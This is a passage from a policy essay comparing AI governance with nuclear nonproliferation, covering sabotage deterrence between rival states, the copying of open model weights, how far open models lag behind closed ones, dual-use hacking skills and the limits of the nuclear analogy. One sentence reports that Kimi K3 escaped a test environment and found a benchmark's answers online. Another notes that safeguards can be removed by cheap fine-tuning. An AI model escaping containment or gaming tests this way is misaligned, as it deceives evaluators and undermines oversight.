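Hendrycks and colleagues rely on threats to restrain rival great powers. They argue that no major state will let another gain overwhelming power through AI, or risk losing control of the technology, so each will sabotage a rival's project if it looks dangerous enough. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and believe it already exists. A state would first spy, then secretly interfere with training, then launch open cyberattacks on cooling or power systems, and bomb data centers only as a late resort.

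Data centers are vulnerable. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, building one deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and enemies could still sabotage it during construction.

The Cold War comparison is misleading, however. Mutual assured destruction was a threat to retaliate after an attack that everyone would notice, whereas MAIM is a threat to strike first against an unfinished project whose purpose is hard to see. That makes it closer to Israel's raid on Osirak, which was based on disputed evidence about what the reactor could do. A government might likewise misjudge a data center and attack one that was only running a chatbot.

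Hendrycks and colleagues recognize this danger and want rivals to agree on which projects are unacceptable and to allow inspections. They suggest that AI systems might one day inspect a site and report only whether it was following the rules. But to prevent such mistakes, inspections would have to come before the threats, and the bombing of Iran shows that attacks can end inspections.

Secret sabotage has another weakness as a deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training often goes wrong on its own, which would help disguise an attack. But a company that blames a failed training run on faulty software will not be deterred from trying again. The attacker might also not know what it had achieved, as the long dispute over Stuxnet's effects suggests.

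Fear of sabotage shows little sign so far of holding anyone back. In August 2024 the largest AI data center had the computing power of 80,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. Colossus 2 now has more than 18 times as much, and its location is public. Supporters of MAIM could answer that no project has yet come close enough to overwhelming power to provoke an attack. If so, the theory is untested, and its first test would come when a government had the least time to find out what its rival was building.

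## What changes once a dangerous AI model has been trained

Chip controls mostly make it harder to train a model. Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, and anyone with a copy of them can run it. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models secret and sell access to the models over the internet. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download.

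### Copying the weights

The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, currently the strongest open-weight model, in November 2026. The model consists of nearly 3 trillion numbers. If each takes up one byte, the whole model is about 3 terabytes and fits on an ordinary external hard drive. Running it takes more equipment, because the weights have to fit in the chips' memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes:

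*3,000 GB ÷ 80 GB = about 38 H100s*

A few dozen chips are enough to run a copy of a trained model, a tiny fraction of what training takes. No satellite would detect a site that small, and a user could also rent the chips. Running thousands of copies at once still takes a lot of hardware, so chip controls can limit how much harm someone does with a model, even if they can't prevent access to it.

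Nuclear accounting looks for missing material, so it would not detect a theft of model weights, because copying a file leaves the original in place. A. Q. Khan also copied blueprints from Urenco, but Pakistan still needed about a decade to turn them into enough enriched uranium for a weapon, whereas someone who copies weights already has the finished model.

A bomb works only once, but a model can repeat the same attack. Developers can't take back an open model once they have released it. They also lose much of their ability to monitor its use or update its safeguards, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) adds that users can cheaply remove a model's safeguards by training it a little further on dangerous data.

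Copying also makes failures of chip controls more serious. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House accused Moonshot in July 2026 of using banned Nvidia chips. If the accusation is true, those chips helped one company make models that anyone can use, including people who could never have bought the chips.

### How long a lead lasts

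*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), by the AI researcher Raschka, measures each major open model's lag as the number of days between a publicly available closed model first reaching the same score on a general index of ability and the open model's weights becoming public. The lag then grows until a better open model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at its release on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December.

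Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI uses its own general index, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* looks only at hacking and related skills. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests, some of them private. Developers can train their models to do well on public tests, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably a better guide.

| What was compared | Lag behind closed models | Source |
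|---|---|---|
| Best open model, December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Best American open model, December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |
| General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Cyber skills | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Public tests | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Private tests | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

All of these lags are under a year. The Soviet Union needed four years to match the first American bomb, even with a spy at Los Alamos, and only a few other governments have built one since. Raschka points out that companies may reach a given score earlier with models they haven't released, so a government that tests models before release could get more warning than the table suggests. A few months' warning is useful if the defense is a software update, but much less so if it takes years to build.

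### One skill for attack and defense

Programmers and criminals want many of the same abilities from an AI model. A model that can fix a security flaw, for example, has much of what it needs to exploit it. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes its security fixes in the browser's code before users receive the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 report in which GLM 5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox for roughly $1,000 each.

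Moonshot tried to separate the two. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data but kept general programming. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without these cuts solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81 percent. The cuts therefore doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. However, the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3 percent, so filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement:

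*(90.5 − 81) ÷ (90.5 − 33.3) = about 17%*

The released model still scored almost as high as one of Anthropic's best on a programming test, which suggests that a company can give up some dangerous skill without ruining its product. But one company's restraint doesn't keep the skill from the public. According to Moonshot, an open model from its rival DeepSeek scored 85.7 percent on the same hacking test.

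Criminals are already using models like these. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. It attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to automated hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", as quoted by Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. (The resellers provide unauthorized access to models over the internet, so keeping weights secret doesn't prevent misuse either.)

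The agency also said that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. In these attacks, AI has mostly made an existing crime faster and cheaper. An organization can also fix its own weak points without knowing who might attack it, a defense no city has against a nuclear bomb.

### Withdrawing a closed model

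A government can still control a model while one company holds the only copies. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 article in the legal publication Lawfare. The models became available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

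An executive order that month had called for a voluntary arrangement in which the government could examine top models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not require licensing, but Lawfare's article describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

The June order could work because customers never had the weights. If Washington could give Moonshot the same order today, it might end the official downloads, but everyone who already had Kimi K3.1 Pro could keep using and sharing it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

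Klyman and Piliero think private development makes AI harder to control. They count 51 notable models from companies in 2023 and only two from governments. The June case suggests that the difficulty depends on where the companies are. Washington could stop an American company within days, but it spent years failing to stop Pakistan's government.

Using this power also has a drawback, because any customer who relied on the two Anthropic models now has a reason to prefer weights that nobody can switch off.

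### The dispute over the nuclear comparison

Several critics think the comparison with nuclear weapons misleads policymakers. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) gives three reasons. First, AI is useful almost everywhere, while the most important use of nuclear technology in world politics is as a weapon. Second, AI has no ingredient that governments can withhold as reliably as plutonium. Third, even a crude bomb transforms a country's position, whereas AI becomes more valuable gradually as it improves. The article favors building on bodies that already set standards for particular industries, such as aviation and medicines.

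The third reason is weaker than it looks, because states such as Japan gain some of the value of having a bomb just by being able to build one. The second reason is partly right, because advanced chips are scarce and training requires many of them, but people who download a finished model need very few.

Klyman and Piliero focus on the line between peaceful and military use. A country can run power reactors without making weapons-grade uranium or separating plutonium, and they write that neither process has a peaceful purpose. But an AI system that helps chemists find drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

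In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich replies that governments negotiated the nuclear line rather than finding it in the technology, and that most proliferation crises were arguments about where it lay. The record supports her. France recycles separated plutonium in power stations, research reactors ran for decades on weapons-grade uranium, and the NPT doesn't mention enrichment or reprocessing.

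But once governments had agreed on a nuclear limit, inspectors could measure whether a state had exceeded it. A laboratory could test a uranium sample to check whether Iran had kept to the enrichment limit in its 2015 deal. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe how a 1987 treaty banned only one of two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. Fujimoto and Benz say AI has no equivalent test that experts would accept as conclusive.

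A score on a hacking test is the closest thing AI has to a quantity inspectors could measure, but it depends on who designed the test and whether the model cheated. In August 2026 Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment and found a benchmark's answers online. The critics therefore have a stronger case when they say that AI lacks a quantity to measure than when they say that it lacks a natural line.

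Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz agrees that the two technologies differ in many ways, and that releasing a model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel, but finds three uses for the comparison that don't require close similarity. It supplies concepts such as deterrence, helps people anticipate what is likely to fail, and makes bold proposals easier to discuss.

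The Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in 1946, would have given an international body a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and some of the works cite this as a warning against any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. Others cite the plan as an inspiration because governments seriously discussed such a radical idea at all.

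Hatz's defense makes the nuclear comparison hard to refute, since a mismatch also counts as a lesson. The review includes only works that had already chosen that comparison, so it can't show whether a comparison with aviation or biology would have been more useful. Still, Hatz and the critics disagree less than they seem to, because the critics mostly object to copying nuclear institutions, and so do many of the works in the review.

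### What could reduce demand

Most states that could have built a bomb gave up little in everyday life by going without one. Few governments or companies would say the same about going without AI. Mozilla's examples of people who want open models include a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models and East African farmers who diagnose cassava diseases on phones with no signal. Nobody could reasonably ask them to give up AI, so any restraint has to apply to something narrower than AI as a whole.

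One possibility is to reduce the demand for owning model weights. Klyman and Piliero describe American agreements under which nearly 50 countries can receive reactor fuel and agree not to enrich uranium themselves. Similarly, a government might accept access to a powerful model hosted by another country instead of owning the weights. It would need confidence that the access would last, which the June withdrawal made harder to promise. A hosted model also wouldn't help people who can't connect to it, such as a farmer with no signal.

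Governments could instead agree to limit how they use AI. Klyman and Piliero point to the 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal commercial secrets by hacking, which did not limit either country's ability to hack. American officials later accused China of breaking the pledge. They also cite the Outer Space Treaty as a precedent, which makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space. A similar rule for AI would give governments a reason to restrain companies that release dangerous models.

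China and the United States may share an interest in stopping the spread of dangerous AI models, as the superpowers did with the bomb. In October 2026 China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting tools that search for software flaws. AsiaOne reports that the draft rules cite the danger to critical infrastructure and government systems. It is less clear whether they would cover a general model that can also write malware.

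None of these measures would persuade a criminal or a terrorist, any more than a security guarantee would have persuaded al-Qaeda.

### Nuclear measures with no counterpart

Many nuclear controls have some equivalent while a model's weights are secret and almost none once they are public.

| Nuclear measure | While one company holds the weights | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting for material | Logs may show copying, but nothing goes missing | None |
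| Export licenses | The government can block access or release | Can stop official downloads but not private copies |
| Removing poorly guarded stocks | The company can delete spare copies and protect the rest | None |
| Seizing stolen material | Works only if police find every copy | None |
| Rewarding a state for disarming | The company can delete the model, though outsiders may doubt that it has | Nobody can show that all copies are gone |
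| Bombing or sabotage | Can stop training or destroy the only copies | Can destroy computers but not the model |

Losing the option to disarm may matter most in the long run. South Africa and Libya could physically give up what they had built or bought, but countries that regret publishing a dangerous model will not be able to do the same.
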